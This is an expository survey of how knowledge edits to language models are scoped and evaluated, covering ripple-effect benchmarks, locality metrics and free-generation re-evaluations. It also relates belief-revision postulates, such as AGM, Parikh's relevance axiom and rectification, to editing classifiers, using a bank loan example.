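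## Setting the scope of an edit: what must change and what must not

The scope criterion covers every input, but an editor can name only a few of the answers that an edit must preserve. Researchers approximate the criterion by sampling prompts and scoring the model on the request itself (reliability, or efficacy), paraphrases (generality, or generalization) and unrelated prompts (locality, or specificity). Since 2023, some benchmarks have also tested consequences of the edit that the model must infer.

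One of the papers that introduced such tests, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, uses the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. Suppose a model places Messi at Paris Saint-Germain, and the request reports as news that Messi joined Inter Miami in July 2023. An editor might sort test prompts like this:

| Test prompt | Status | Reason |
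|---|---|---|
| Which team does Lionel Messi play for? | In scope | The request itself |
| What club is Messi at these days? | In scope | Paraphrase |
| Does Messi still play for Paris Saint-Germain? | In scope | A footballer plays for one club at a time |
| Which league does Messi play in? | In scope | Follows from the league Inter Miami plays in |
| Which club employs the captain of Argentina's 2022 World Cup team? | In scope | Describes Messi without the name |
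| Which team does Cristiano Ronaldo play for? | Out of scope | Different player |
| Where was Messi born? | Out of scope | The move doesn't affect it |
| Which club did Messi play for in 2022? | Out of scope | The request is news, so the history stands |
| What is the population of Poland? | Out of scope | Unrelated |
| In which country does Messi live? | Disputed | Probably the United States, but the request doesn't guarantee it |
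| Does Messi speak English? | Disputed | Somewhat more likely than before |

Cohen and colleagues list the footballer's country of residence among the facts the edit should change. A stricter editor would object that a footballer can live in one country and play in another.

### What specificity tests miss

Benchmarks usually test specificity in one of two ways, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both. Some tests compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset. But an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model agreed with the dataset on only about a third of 2,000 such questions. Even on that third, the strict scoring rule accepted only 0.5 percent of the model's answers, because the model worded them differently from the dataset.

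The other kind of test compares two probabilities. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tester then asks the model where Mike works, who is also employed by the Illinois institute. The edit passes if the model still gives Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts, even if its most probable answer is now Stanford.

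Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the strength of its penalty for disturbing other memories by a factor of 10,000. The score on the probability test stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 percent, but the share of the test's prompts on which the model kept its most probable next token fell from 95.4 to 74.1 percent as the penalty weakened. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model with the original, either by KL divergence or by how many of the top few tokens they share. Any change on out-of-scope prompts is unwanted, so measuring output divergence there does not penalize the intended edit. However, their version compares only the first token after the question, and someone still has to choose the prompts.

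That choice affects the result because damage tends to be greatest close to the target. Removing virology, for example, may damage what the model knows about allergies. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on 352,961 generated multiple-choice questions at varying distances in meaning from 584 biology topics. With every method, accuracy dropped most near the removed material and less further away, so an editor who tests only distant subjects will miss most of the harm.

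### Similar wording and learned classifiers

A simple way to set the scope of an edit is to apply it to every input that resembles the edit prompt. Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and store the vector that the model computes for the edit prompt, together with the new answer. If the vector for a later prompt lies within a set distance of the stored one, the system uses the stored answer.

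*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the edit prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is." The prompt "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is a paraphrase, while "The twin city of Portsmouth is" differs by one word but is about another place. In the model's vector space, the Portsmouth prompt is often closer to the edit prompt than the paraphrase is. When it is, any threshold wide enough to include the paraphrase also includes the Portsmouth prompt. On a sample of CounterFact edits, an unrelated prompt was closer than a paraphrase in 46 percent of cases for a small T5 model, 10 percent for GPT-2 XL and 11 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

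A tight threshold protects unrelated prompts but keeps the edit from applying to most paraphrases. On Llama 2, GRACE, which uses such a threshold, left the answers to 99.7 percent of unrelated prompts unchanged but gave the new answer on only 0.2 percent of paraphrases. Rizwan and colleagues instead trained a small network to move paraphrases closer to the edit and unrelated prompts further away. After 2,000 edits, their system answered 90.6 percent of paraphrases correctly and preserved 86.9 percent of unrelated answers. The network needs labeled examples of both kinds of prompt, so someone must first decide which of those examples the edit should cover.

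SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns the boundary with a classifier, which estimates whether a new input falls within the scope of any edit stored in an external memory. If it does, a separate model answers using the edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. Unlike a distance threshold, a classifier can in principle learn that a question about Messi's league depends on Messi's club, but its performance depends on the training examples. When Rizwan and colleagues tested SERAC on Llama 2 with 2,000 CounterFact edits, it got 99.2 percent of the requests right but only 65.1 percent of the paraphrases, and it preserved 37.2 percent of unrelated answers. *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) describes a later system, PokeMQA, which has the language model break a complex question into simple ones and also uses a trained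 scope detector. Breaking up the question should make classification easier, since direct questions about an edited fact are easier to recognize.

Methods that change the weights are also sensitive to wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, edited a model with AlphaEdit and then asked it about unrelated facts, using either nearly the same words as the edit prompt or different ones. The most probable next token changed on 56.6 percent of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3 percent of the others. Similar wording raised the rate of change by about seven percentage points, but most of the damage occurred without it.

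### Consequences that follow by logic

Under a stricter definition, a prompt is in scope if the request logically entails its new answer. Few interesting answers follow from the request alone. For example, we can infer Messi's league from "Messi plays for Inter Miami" only if we add that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer, so the editor also has to decide which background facts to hold fixed.

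Cohen and colleagues took those facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote logical rules by hand for 54 relations. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The edited model should

- name Prince as a sibling of that person (logical generalization);
- use the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do (composition with a fact about the new answer);
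- include the new sibling when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (composition with a fact about Prince);
- do the same when asked about Prince Roger Nelson (aliases);
- still count Tyka Nelson as a sibling (preservation);
- still name the same mother (relation specificity).

In 2023 tests by Cohen and colleagues, the average scores of ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Missing background knowledge is unlikely to explain these scores, because the tests used only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Editing well-known subjects was especially hard. With ROME on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have more facts that depend on them. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses chains of logical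 rules to try to carry an edit through to its consequences.

MQuAKE, also from 2023, asks questions that take two to four steps. In an example that *K-Edit* (2025) repeats, one edit moves the series *True Detective* from HBO to ABC and another moves ABC's headquarters from New York to Los Angeles. The model must then say where the broadcaster of *True Detective* has its headquarters. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) rejects the common 3,000-question version of the benchmark because so many of its items conflict, and uses a cleaned version, MQuAKE-2002. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) scores leniently, counting a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would give a third answer.

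### Re-evaluations with free generation

Many editing papers score answers by teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks its prediction for each next token. Even if the model would have begun with the wrong word, it is given the right one before it predicts the rest, and "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict after "Massachusetts." Scoring also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses anything the model would have added.

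*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edits under conditions closer to ordinary use than the usual procedure. They put instructions before the question, let the model write freely until it stopped, and had another language model judge the result. Their dataset, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering collections. Across six editing methods and three models, average efficacy on QAEdit was 95.6 percent under the usual procedure and 38.9 percent under theirs. On CounterFact, it fell from 96.5 to 55.7 percent, so the new questions can't account for most of the drop. GRACE fell from 99.9 to 1.8 percent on QAEdit with Llama 3, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. When they made 1,000 edits in sequence, average success was about 10 percent.

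Newer methods do much better on the request itself. In a test from *KLOD*, a Llama 3 model generated text freely on 500 CounterFact cases after 3,000 edits. The best methods reproduced the new answer exactly on at least 99.6 percent of the edit prompts, but on only 48.0 to 61.6 percent of the paraphrases. Efficacy on short facts is now close to solved, but generalization to paraphrases is not. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) adds that even free generation tests only a model's output, so it can't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one internally.

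*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the RippleEdits tests with free generation, making 100 single edits to popular subjects. It compares Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Preservation was perfect in every condition, so in the example above Tyka Nelson would remain Prince's sibling. But accuracy on other facts about the same subject, such as Prince's mother, ranged from 41 to 65 percent for Llama and Qwen and from 51 to 73 percent for the diffusion models. The scores cover only the 18 to 99 edits per condition that passed an initial check, so the comparison between models is weak. Even so, the low scores suggest that facts about the edited subject need separate tests.

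### Consequences that are only probable

Messi's move to Miami doesn't establish that he speaks English, but it is some evidence that he does. In probability theory, a claim $B$ is irrelevant to a request $A$ if $P(B\mid A)=P(B)$. Taken literally, this definition puts almost everything in scope, because most facts about a person shift each other's probabilities a little. An editor can ignore shifts below some threshold, but still has to know how large they are. Hase and colleagues doubt that surveys can supply the probabilities. If half the respondents put the probability that a newly found vertebrate is venomous at 0.1 and half put it at 0.9, the average is 0.5, which none of them believes.

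Hase and colleagues therefore built a training corpus for which the right probabilities are known. They took entities and ten relations from Wikidata and paired the relations so that one influences the other. For example, education influences occupation, place of birth influences citizenship, and a player's position influences their team. From these they generated 204 million tokens of simple, deliberately noisy sentences about 100,000 facts. For each fact, the corpus has ten plain statements, of which at least six name the correct object and the rest may name another. It also has sentences that call a statement true or false, and sentences with "and," "or" and "not." They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on this corpus until it had memorized over 90 percent of the facts.

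The answer key comes from a Bayesian model that learns from the same corpus, mostly by counting. If $n_o$ sentences give object $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$, then

$$p(o\mid s,r)=\frac{1+n_o}{\sum_{o'}(1+n_{o'})}.$$

For a dependent relation $r_d$, such as occupation, it averages over the possible objects $o_u$ of the relation $r_u$ that influences it:

$$p(o_d\mid s,r_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\,p(o_u\mid s,r_u).$$

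An edit request counts as just enough new sentences to raise the requested fact's probability to at least 0.95. Suppose there are three schools, and seven sentences say that Ann attended the first, three say the second and none say the third. Adding one to each school's count gives the second school a probability of $4/13\approx0.31$. Raising it to 0.95 takes 167 more sentences saying that she attended the second school, since $(4+167)/(13+167)=0.95$. If 60 percent of that school's graduates are politicians and 10 percent of the other schools' graduates are, the probability that Ann is a politician should rise from 0.25 to 0.575.

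Hase and colleagues prepared 5,000 test cases and edited the language model by fine-tuning rank-one changes to its feed-forward matrices for 40 steps, a procedure very similar to ROME. The table shows how often the language model's answers matched the Bayesian model's, before and after editing. The last column covers only the requests that should change the answer to the dependent question.

| Question about | All requests | Requests that change the dependent answer |
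|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.97 → 0.01 |
| The same relation for another subject | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Another relation for another subject | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.98 → 0.98 |

When one of these edits should have changed a dependent answer, the model gave the right new answer 1 percent of the time. In these cases, the average error in its probabilities fell from 0.20 to 0.04 for the edited fact but rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for dependent facts. An evaluator who tested only the request and other subjects would miss these failures and call the edits nearly perfect. The edited model also often failed to call the new sentence true. Across all requests, the average gap between the probability it gave a fact and the probability it gave to that fact being true grew from 0.40 to 0.52. Its errors with "and,"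 "or" and "not" were already large before editing and barely changed.

When the edit corrected a fact that the model had failed to learn in training, accuracy on that fact rose from 0 to 1.00, and accuracy on the dependent fact fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. Hase and colleagues tried a single editing method on a small model, so a larger model might do better.

The Bayesian model used as the answer key is also open to question. In one test case, an edit gives the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, and the model switches her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician because its formula predicts occupation from education alone. A person who had read several times that Coates was a producer would probably still believe it after hearing about a different university. The 1 percent therefore measures agreement with one strict set of assumptions, and Hase and colleagues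 accept that other Bayesian models would be reasonable too.

### Parikh's relevance axiom

In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed a version of specificity for belief revision that the AGM postulates don't guarantee. The postulates allow an operator that, whenever a new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, discards all of them and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, and who should be able to give up either belief without losing the other. Under this operator, she would lose her belief about Shakespeare when she learned that the car was gone.

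Parikh's axiom rules this out. Suppose the belief set $K$ consists of everything that follows from two sentences, $\chi$ and $\varphi$, that have no vocabulary in common. If the new sentence $p$ uses only the vocabulary of $\chi$, then

$$K*p=Cn\big((Cn(\chi)\circ p)\cup\{\varphi\}\big),$$

where $\circ$ is a revision within the vocabulary of $\chi$. Everything in $\varphi$ survives. Only vocabulary that a belief really needs counts, or "essential propositional variables," as Gabbay and Schlechta (2009), in *Independence*, put it. "The car is here, and it is either raining or not" says nothing about rain. The division into parts isn't arbitrary either, since every theory with a finite vocabulary has a unique finest division, a result that *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) reports.

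Consider again the room where exactly one of a book and a magazine is on the floor. We also believe that if the heating is on, the window is shut. With $b$, $g$, $h$ and $w$ for book, magazine, heating and window, the two parts are

$$\chi=(b\leftrightarrow\neg g),\qquad \varphi=(h\rightarrow w).$$

Someone reports that both the book and the magazine are on the floor. This contradicts $\chi$, so we give $\chi$ up, and the axiom requires us to keep the belief about the heating. If we also believe that the book is never on the floor when the window is shut, because only the wind knocks it down ($w\rightarrow\neg b$), this belief links the two parts, and the belief set no longer divides. The axiom then no longer requires us to keep the heating rule, although the report gives us no more reason to doubt it than before. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) discusses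 such undivided belief sets and extends the axiom to some of them by translating the beliefs into a different vocabulary.

The axiom can also protect too much. Let $m$ be "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" and $f$ be "Messi plays in the French league," and suppose we believe both. The belief set generated by $m$ and $f$ splits into two parts, one for $m$ and one for $f$. The rule "if $m$, then $f$" doesn't connect them, because it already follows from $f$. When we learn that $m$ is false, the axiom requires us to keep $f$, so we still believe that Messi plays in the French league. We could use names and relations as the vocabulary instead of whole sentences, but then every belief about Messi shares the name "Messi," so the axiom no longer protects our belief about his birthplace.

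A language model seldom divides cleanly under either choice. Its facts form a network in which a few steps lead from Messi to Miami, to hurricanes, to insurance. *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences* handles such chains by grading relevance by how many intermediate beliefs it takes to connect two sentences. That suits a network better, but the editor again needs a cutoff. The facts also share weights, so editing one can disturb another even when they have no words in common. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes side effects on other facts about the same entity from side effects between facts with entangled internal representations, and notes that tests organized by entity often miss the second kind.

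### Does the criterion assume its own answer?

A skeptic can object that the scope criterion only restates the problem, because whoever writes the tests must already have done the hard part, which is working out what follows from the request. Cohen and colleagues concede that it's unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

The objection is right about a complete specification, but an evaluator can reject a bad edit without one. If an edit to Messi's club also changes Ronaldo's, the edit is wrong, whether or not it should also change where Messi lives. The evaluator can score the clear prompts and report the disputed ones separately. The other measures don't avoid the difficulty. Output divergence depends on a choice of inputs, and a local patch such as REASSURE's applies to every input in the same linear region, whether or not that input is related to the edit.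 An edit can do well on both measures and still fail to change the model's output that Messi plays in the French league.

The person who writes the request doesn't have to work out every consequence. RippleEdits derives them from a database and a set of rules. They can also come from the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. On randomly chosen facts, Cohen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 82.5 percent on the ripple tests with the fact in its prompt and 48.7 percent after a ROME edit. When the prompted model failed, it usually declined to answer (71 percent of a sample of failures, against 45 percent with ROME), which is easier to spot than a confident mistake. The person making the edit could collect the prompted model's answers beforehand, correct them by hand, and test the edited model against them. This won't help when the facts leave many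 answers possible. If a prime minister moves out and nobody knows where to, for example, the only clear error is to keep giving the old address.

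## Postulates for an edit that adds or corrects

To test the scope of an edit, an evaluator needs an answer key that covers what else the request implies. Testing a postulate doesn't require one, because a postulate only relates the edited model to the original model and the request. For example, an evaluator can check whether an edit leaves a model unchanged when the model already meets the request. Belief revision has a standard list of postulates, but they must be adapted to apply to a trained model, and the adapted version permits some very large edits.

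### The revision postulates

In 1991, Katsuno and Mendelzon restated the AGM postulates for beliefs that a single propositional formula $\varphi$ can express. In the table, $\varphi*\mu$ is $\varphi$ revised by the new information $\mu$, $\models$ means "implies," and $\equiv$ means "is equivalent to."

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (success) | $\varphi*\mu\models\mu$ | We believe the new information afterwards |
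| R2 | If $\varphi\wedge\mu$ is consistent, then $\varphi*\mu\equiv\varphi\wedge\mu$ | If the new information fits our beliefs, we simply add it |
| R3 (consistency) | If $\mu$ is consistent, then so is $\varphi*\mu$ | Only contradictory information can leave us with contradictory beliefs |
| R4 (extensionality) | If $\varphi\equiv\varphi'$ and $\mu\equiv\mu'$, then $\varphi*\mu\equiv\varphi'*\mu'$ | Wording makes no difference |
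| R5 | $(\varphi*\mu)\wedge\mu'\models\varphi*(\mu\wedge\mu')$ | Revising by $\mu$ and then adding $\mu'$ gives us everything that revising by both at once would |
| R6 | If $(\varphi*\mu)\wedge\mu'$ is consistent, then $\varphi*(\mu\wedge\mu')\models(\varphi*\mu)\wedge\mu'$ | If $\mu'$ fits the revised beliefs, it gives us nothing more than that |

Vacuity follows from R2, because if consistent beliefs already imply $\mu$, adding $\mu$ changes nothing.

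Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, in *General Belief Revision*, list the eight original AGM postulates, which impose the same conditions on belief sets. A theorem that Adam Grove proved in 1988 describes the many operators that satisfy them. An operator satisfies the postulates exactly when we can rank all possible worlds by plausibility, with the worlds our beliefs allow in first place, so that revising by $\mu$ selects the most plausible worlds in which $\mu$ is true:

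$$[\varphi*\mu]=\min([\mu],\preceq_\varphi).$$

Any such ranking is acceptable, even one with only two levels (the worlds that $\varphi$ allows and all the others). That ranking gives the all-forgetting operator that Parikh's axiom rules out.

### Why a classifier needs its own postulates

A classifier that sorts inputs into positive and negative also corresponds to the formula that is true of exactly the positive inputs. Schwind and colleagues use a bank's loan classifier as their example. Its inputs are whether an applicant has a high income ($p$), owns a home ($q$), has no debts ($r$) and has repaid an earlier loan ($s$), so we can write each applicant as four binary digits. The classifier is $\varphi=p\wedge q\wedge r$, and it approves the profiles 1110 and 1111.

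Here 1110 and 1111 are two kinds of applicant, and the bank can lend to both. If $\varphi$ were a belief, they would be rival candidates for the one true world, and ruling one out would mean learning something. Suppose an expert tells the bank to approve 1111 and 0011. The expert's set and the classifier's set share 1111, so R2 would require the bank to approve only 1111. The bank would then reject 1110, which nobody had questioned, and 0011, which the expert had said to approve. R1 is also unsuitable because it would forbid the bank to approve anyone outside the expert's list. R3 has no purpose here because a classifier that approves nobody is strict but not contradictory.

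Including the label in the formula as another variable doesn't help, since revision can then leave inputs unlabeled. In an example from Coste-Marquis and Marquis, a classifier gives the positive label exactly when an input has both of two features, but according to more reliable knowledge, the label should be positive exactly when the input has the first feature without the second. R2 requires joining the two formulas with "and". Together they imply that the first feature is absent and the label is negative, so every input that has the first feature loses its label.

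Schwind and colleagues therefore wrote new postulates for adding positive examples. Here $\mu$ describes the new examples, and $\varphi\oplus\mu$ is the edited classifier.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (success) | $\mu\models\varphi\oplus\mu$ | The edited classifier accepts every new example |
| P2 (vacuity) | If $\mu\models\varphi$, then $\varphi\oplus\mu\equiv\varphi$ | If the classifier already accepted them all, it stays the same |
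| P3 (extensionality) | If $\varphi\equiv\varphi'$ and $\mu\equiv\mu'$, then $\varphi\oplus\mu\equiv\varphi'\oplus\mu'$ | Only the labels matter, however someone has written them down |
| P4 | If $\psi\models\varphi\oplus\mu$, then $\varphi\oplus\mu\equiv\varphi\oplus(\mu\vee\psi)$ | If the edited classifier also accepts a second batch, including that batch in the request would have made no difference |

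P1 reverses the implication in R1, so the new examples imply the result. It also assumes that the examples are certainly right, so learning algorithms that tolerate noise, such as decision trees with pruning, violate it. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, want success to hold while a developer is debugging a classifier, but not after deployment, when existing knowledge should take priority over feedback from a large group of users. One weaker version of success accepts only part of a user's correction. They warn that this can introduce bias, for instance if a correction meant for everyone is applied only to one ethnic minority.

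A representation theorem describes all the operators that satisfy P1 to P4. For each classifier there must be a function $f_\varphi$ that turns the set $W$ of new examples into the set of inputs that the edited classifier accepts, so that $[\varphi\oplus\mu]=f_\varphi([\mu])$. The function must meet four conditions:

- $W\subseteq f_\varphi(W)$;
- if $W\subseteq[\varphi]$, then $f_\varphi(W)=[\varphi]$;
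- equivalent classifiers have the same function;
- if $W\subseteq W'\subseteq f_\varphi(W)$, then $f_\varphi(W')=f_\varphi(W)$.

These conditions restate the postulates one by one. Unlike Grove's theorem, this theorem involves no ranking or distance, and it does not limit the size of an edit.

### Five edits to the loan classifier

The bank's classifier turns down Bob, who has a low income and rents his home but has no debts and has repaid an earlier loan (profile 0011). Alice, the loan officer, remembers two good customers, Cindy and Dan, with the profile 0101. She is sure that both profiles deserve a loan, and she wants the classifier to treat similar applicants better in future. Schwind and colleagues define five possible edits in response to her request.

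If the classifier gets any new example wrong, the trivial edit makes it approve everyone. The drastic edit makes it approve only the new examples, while the basic edit adds the new examples to those it already approved.

Dilation uses Hamming distance, the number of features in which two profiles differ. It approves every profile within distance $k$ of a profile that the old classifier approved, where $k$ is the smallest distance that includes the new examples. Both 0011 and 0101 differ from 1111 in two features, so $k=2$. The old classifier ignores $s$, so a profile lies within distance 2 of one it approved whenever at least one of $p$, $q$ and $r$ is true.

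Min-generalization pairs each new example with the nearest old approval and keeps only the features on which they agree. The nearest old approval to both new examples is 1111. It agrees with 0011 on $r$ and $s$, and with 0101 on $q$ and $s$, so the edited classifier approves anyone with $r\wedge s$ or $q\wedge s$.

| Edit | Edited classifier | Profiles approved | Labels changed, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
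| Trivial | Everyone | 16 | 14 |
| Dilation | $p\vee q\vee r$ | 14 | 12 |
| Min-generalization | $s\wedge(q\vee r)$ | 6 | 6 |
| Drastic | 0011 and 0101 only | 2 | 4 |
| Basic | $\varphi$, plus 0011 and 0101 | 4 | 2 |

All five edits satisfy P1 to P4, so the postulates don't select a minimal edit. The smallest edit doesn't look like the best one either. After the basic edit, the bank lends to Bob but refuses 0111, an applicant who differs from Bob only in owning a home. Dilation approves 0111, but it also approves 1000, who has debts, rents a home and has never repaid a loan. Min-generalization approves 0111 and refuses 1000, but it withdraws approval from 1110, whom Alice never mentioned. An editor who wants the classifier to generalize therefore needs some knowledge of loans.

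Many requests also include negative examples, as when a model should accept "Sheinbaum" and reject "López Obrador." Suppose Alice adds that Emir, with the profile 0100, should not get a loan. Dilation has just produced $p\vee q\vee r$, which approves him. We could dilate the refusals too, refusing every profile within some distance of an old refusal. The old refusal nearest to Emir, 0000, is one step away, so the classifier would now refuse everyone with fewer than two of $p$, $q$ and $r$. That includes Bob, Cindy and Dan, so the negative edit would undo the positive one. Schwind and colleagues show that dilating first and then removing only the listed negative examples avoids this problem and satisfies their combined postulates for requests of both kinds.

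### Rectification

Coste-Marquis and Marquis defined a stricter operation called rectification, which changes a classifier to comply with background knowledge $T$. This knowledge can consist of examples or general rules. Their three main postulates require the changed classifier to still give every input exactly one classification, comply with $T$ on every input, and keep the old classification wherever the old classifier already complied.

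Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2022) prove in *Rectifying Mono-Label Boolean Classifiers* that with two classes only one operator satisfies the postulates. If $T$ requires neither label for an input, or is inconsistent for that input, there is no requirement to meet and the input keeps its label. It also keeps its label if $T$ requires the one it already has. If $T$ requires the other label, the input must switch to it. The postulates therefore determine the label of every input. When an input can have several labels at once, the result is no longer unique, since correcting one label leaves open whether another should change as well.

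For Bob, Cindy and Dan, rectification gives the same result as the basic edit. It changes only their two profiles, which every edit that satisfies P1 must change. Schwind and colleagues object that rectification therefore cannot generalize at all, which makes it unsuitable for learning from examples as they arrive. But $T$ can contain rules, so the editor can write the generalization into the request.

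The 2022 paper also uses a loan example, but with different features and a strange original classifier. Alice supplies one rule to approve applicants with low incomes and no debts, and another to refuse applicants who have never repaid a loan.

| Income | Has repaid a loan | Has debts | Before | Alice's rules | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | No | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | No | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
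| High | Yes | No | Refuse | No demand | Refuse |
| High | Yes | Yes | Refuse | No demand | Refuse |
| Low | No | No | Refuse | Contradictory | Refuse |
| Low | No | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low | Yes | No | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Approve | No demand | Approve |

The rectified classifier approves only applicants who have low incomes and have repaid a loan. It still refuses people with high incomes, no debts and a good record, because the original classifier refused them and neither rule covers them. Rectification makes every change the request requires, so its quality depends entirely on how complete the request is. A language-model system that stores exact prompts with their new answers has the same limitation.

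### Testing the three measures

Suppose an editing procedure picks, from all the models that meet the request, the one closest to the original under some distance. Most of the postulates then hold whatever the distance is. Success holds because every candidate meets the request. Vacuity holds because a model that already meets the request is at distance zero from itself. P4 holds because any model that meets both request A and request B also meets A, so if the closest model that meets A also meets B, it is the closest that meets both. The exception is extensionality, which depends on how we measure distance.

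The table gives the results for each measure, along with the assumptions behind them.

| Measure | Success | Vacuity | Extensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance | Holds if some permitted weights meet the request | Holds exactly | Fails, unless equivalent models always have the same weights |
| Output divergence | Holds if some permitted weights meet the request | Holds on the stated inputs, but behavior elsewhere may change | Holds on the stated inputs if both models can reach the same functions and the closest solution is unique |
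| Scope criterion | Holds if some weights give all the required answers at once | Holds if "already met" covers every in-scope input | Holds for the most probable answers if equivalent requests have the same scope |

The success column assumes that a closest solution exists. A request for probability 1 has none, because softmax can bring a token's probability arbitrarily close to 1 but never to exactly 1. A request for at least 0.95 avoids the problem. Success also depends on treating the request as a strict requirement. Many methods instead add a term to the training loss that penalizes distance from the original model, so they may not fully meet the request if doing so would move the model too far. The KL penalty that stopped a model from learning swapped arithmetic symbols is an example.

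Penalties can violate vacuity as well. Suppose the request is for a probability of at least 0.95, and the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.96. Let $\delta$ be the change in that answer's logit relative to the alternatives, and let the training objective be $-\ln p+0.05\,\delta^2$. The minimum is at $\delta\approx0.30$, where the probability is 0.97, so training changes a model that already met the request. This happens because squared distance and KL divergence both have zero slope at zero change, so even a small slope in the training loss moves the model. A penalty of $0.05\,|\delta|$ would leave this model unchanged, because its slope of 0.05 exceeds the loss's slope of 0.04 at that point. The editor can also test the model on the request first and skip the edit if it passes.

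Whether vacuity is compatible with the scope criterion depends on what counts as already meeting a request. A model may name Sheinbaum as Mexico's president and still answer that the president is a man. If naming her is enough to meet the request, vacuity rules out any change, but the scope criterion requires correcting the second answer. The conflict disappears if vacuity applies only to models that already answer every in-scope question correctly.

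Parameter distance violates extensionality, as the rescaled network showed. Output divergence satisfies it in principle, but gradient descent starts from the weights and usually stops before reaching the minimum, so equivalent models may no longer be equivalent after the edit.

The meaning of "equivalent" also depends on the measure. Suppose one model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.51. They are equivalent if we compare only their most probable answers, but a small disturbance from the same edit could change the second model's answer and not the first's. So an editor who cares only about answers but minimizes output divergence can get different answers after the edit from two models that gave the same answers before it. The scope criterion prevents this by fixing every answer after the edit.

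### Does AGM rest on minimal change?

Textbook accounts often present AGM as a theory of minimal change. Delgrande and colleagues, for example, treat the principle that we should retain as much as possible of our prior beliefs as a key assumption. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott argues that AGM doesn't follow this principle, even though many researchers, including Rott, proclaim it.

The argument begins with the obvious way to compare revisions, by the sets of beliefs on which they differ from the original. In the earlier example, we believe that the car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, and we then learn that the car is gone. A revision that keeps the belief about Shakespeare seems closer to our old beliefs than one that drops it, but neither set of differences contains the other. The second revision loses the belief about Shakespeare, while the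 first adds a sentence that we didn't believe before and that the second lacks, "The car is gone and Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*."

Rott proves that this always happens when new information $\alpha$ contradicts the old beliefs $K$. Let $K'$ and $K''$ be different candidate revisions, and let $\beta$ be a sentence in $K''$ but not in $K'$. Then $\neg\alpha\vee\beta$ is in $K$ and $K''$ but not in $K'$, because together with $\alpha$ it would imply $\beta$. So only $K'$ differs from $K$ on that sentence. Only $K''$ differs from $K$ on $\alpha\wedge\beta$, which is in $K''$ but in neither $K$ nor $K'$. Every candidate is therefore minimal by this standard, including the one that discards everything except $\alpha$.

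Counting the differences doesn't help either. With only the car and Shakespeare to talk about, there are 16 non-equivalent sentences, and both candidates differ from our old beliefs on 8. If the old beliefs leave more than one possibility open, forgetting everything even gives the smaller count.

Classifiers don't have this problem. Any successful edit must change every label that the basic edit changes, so the basic edit is minimal without a ranking. Minimal change therefore selects a particular edit for classifiers, which it doesn't do for belief sets, but that edit never generalizes.

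The other principle Rott attacks is that we should give up our least entrenched beliefs, meaning the ones we'd be most willing to abandon. Suppose we believe that Ann is abroad and that the shop is open, and we are surer about Ann. Then we are also surer of "If the shop is open, Ann is abroad" than of the shop being open, since the conditional follows from Ann being abroad. When we learn that Ann is at home, we have to give up either the conditional or the belief about the shop. AGM permits us to keep the belief about the shop and drop the conditional, although the conditional was more entrenched. That seems sensible, and Rott concludes that the principle is at fault, not AGM.

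Rott argues that Grove's theorem, which represents revision as selecting the closest worlds, doesn't by itself justify minimal change. The proof constructs the ranking of worlds from the operator's behavior, so we'd need a further argument to read that ranking as a measure of closeness. Defending minimal change by starting from contraction also runs into a problem. Contraction only removes beliefs, so we can say that one result preserves more than another. But once we add the new sentence, the result that preserved more also produces more beliefs that we never held.

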